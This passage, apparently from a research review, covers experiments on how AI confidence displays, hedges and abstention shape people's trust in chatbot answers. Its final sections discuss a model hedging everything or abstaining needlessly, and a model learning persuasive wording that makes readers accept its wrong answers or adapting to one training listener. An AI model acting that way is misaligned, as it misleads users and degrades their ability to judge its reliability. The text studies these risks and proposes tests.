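Highlighting individual words made people agree with the model more often, although a warning should make them agree less often. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, though a separate breakdown in the paper shows a rise of about 11 points for wrong ones. Detecting a 6-point change in agreement with wrong answers would take more than 1,000 independent judgments per group, and detecting an 11-point change would take more than 300, but each group made only 192. None of the displays significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers, which was between 62% and 66%.

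People who saw the argument diagram clicked on fewer links and searched the web on 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no information about uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that readers may treat the diagram as a substitute for independent checking. However, people with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions when the model was wrong and 16% when it was right, so the drop in searching came mostly from right answers, where a search was least needed.

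People with the single score also reported searching more often when the model was wrong (51% against 40%). One participant described having to "really dig" to check a response scored at around 50%. Comments about the single score and the diagram were mostly positive. Some people used the highlighted words to decide what to check, but others found them distracting.

The three displays differed in visual design and in the source of their confidence scores, as well as in level of detail. The highlights came from token probabilities, while the other two used percentages the model generated as text. The researchers argue that using one method for all three would have been unrealistic. They also left the model's overconfidence largely uncorrected, so better calibrated scores might have helped people more.

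In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer came with no indicator, source icons alone, or one of four confidence indicators: a high or low label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" with source icons.

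The indicators had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. The form of the indicator did not significantly change this effect, so a sentence in the answer worked about as well as a label beneath it. Hedges had a far larger effect in the Marvin game, where people saw only the hedge. A confidence cue seems to affect readers much less when they can also see a full, fluent answer.

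After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, and correctness mattered far more than anything else. Trust fell furthest when an answer with a high-confidence indicator turned out to be wrong. This may be partly because trust started higher, since high-confidence indicators had made people view the answer more favourably.

The experiment assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so it measured how people respond to expressed confidence, not how much well-calibrated confidence would help them. It also recorded people's opinions of the answers rather than their decisions, and someone who rates an answer 3.6 out of 5 might still follow it.

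In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues found that most people preferred percentages to labels, yet participants in the experiment trusted percentages least. Low trust isn't necessarily a fault, since trust is only useful when the answer is right. A bigger problem is that interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

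People may also rarely look for such a signal. The same researchers surveyed 1,000 AI users about how they check a chatbot's answers. Searching online and reading the sources were among the most common methods, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. But 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. A chatbot would therefore have to state its confidence without being asked, and explain what the number means.

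### Side effects of training for calibration

A model can reduce false acceptances by hedging everything. The sign of this is that acceptance falls as much for right answers as for wrong ones, while AUROC stays the same. RALC showed this pattern in simulation when it relied on how confident the original answers sounded. Warren and colleagues cite a study with people in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made readers reject more right answers.

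A model should base its hedges on a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, such as agreement among its sampled answers. Comparing readers who see these hedges with a group who see randomly placed ones would show whether this works. Readers may also learn to ignore hedges that appear everywhere, so the test should run long enough to show whether their effect fades.

When a model abstains, it loses some answers it would have gotten right, and accuracy on attempted questions doesn't include that loss. The clearest measure is how many right answers readers accept per 100 questions asked, including those the model declined. On LACIE's 1,000 test questions, the trained Mistral-7B lost about 84 right answers by abstaining and avoided 168 wrong ones. If readers would otherwise have accepted all of these answers, abstaining was worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does more than half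 as much harm as a right one does good. Llama3-70B lost about 155 and avoided 175, so a wrong answer would have to do nearly 90% as much harm for abstaining to be worthwhile.

Band and colleagues avoid much of this loss by having the model give its best guess with a probability. Extra training against needless refusals may also help, as it seems to have done for the Llama chat models. A test with people should count the model's "I don't know" separately from wrong answers that readers reject, because readers can judge the wording only when they receive an answer.

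The evidence that training makes models rude is thin. It consists mainly of examples such as "Pearl Harbor. Duh.", which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found when they read LACIE's answers, and nobody measured whether readers minded. Acceptance rates won't show this, since a reader can believe an answer and still dislike it. Warren and colleagues asked people how likely they were to use a chatbot and recommend it, and the same questions would work here.

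A second model could make the answers more polite, much as Liu, Caciularu and colleagues use a rewriting stage to fit hedges to an audience. But politeness adds words, and people tend to believe longer explanations, so the developer would need to repeat the reader test on the polite version.

Miscalibration on new topics is the best documented side effect. RLCR's calibration error was several times as large on unfamiliar datasets as on the questions it had trained on, and how often answers with the same hedge are correct also varies by subject. An average over all topics can hide this when overconfidence on one topic cancels underconfidence on another. The test should therefore report readers' calibration for each topic and include topics absent from the training data.

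Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled questions often helps. Duan and colleagues fitted their values for GPT-4o's phrases using 300 questions from each dataset. After a standard correction that maps scores to observed accuracy, average ECE on two maths datasets and a medical one fell from 0.13 to 0.03. However, this only improves the numbers that software attaches to the phrases. Readers still see the same "very likely", so the wording has to change as well. Recalibration also doesn't help with subjects that have no labelled questions.

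The most serious risk is that the model learns which cues lead readers to accept an answer and uses them when it is wrong. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training rewards persuasive wording on correct answers, and the model will use the same wording on wrong answers it cannot distinguish from correct ones. If readers have learned to trust that wording, those mistakes will be more convincing than before.

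So far there is no direct evidence that LACIE or a similar method has had this effect. In LACIE's test, people accepted 32 wrong answers before training and 17 after, but the paper doesn't compare the content of the two sets. If the later answers contained more detail or more invented experience, that would be a warning sign even though the total fell.

Another warning sign would be if the listener used in training accepted fewer and fewer wrong answers while people, or a listener from another model family, accepted as many as before. The speaker would then have adapted to that one listener. Training against several listeners would make this harder, and so would updating them with human judgments of the speaker's latest answers. Each final test should use new people, because the speaker may also have adapted to anyone whose judgments shaped its training.
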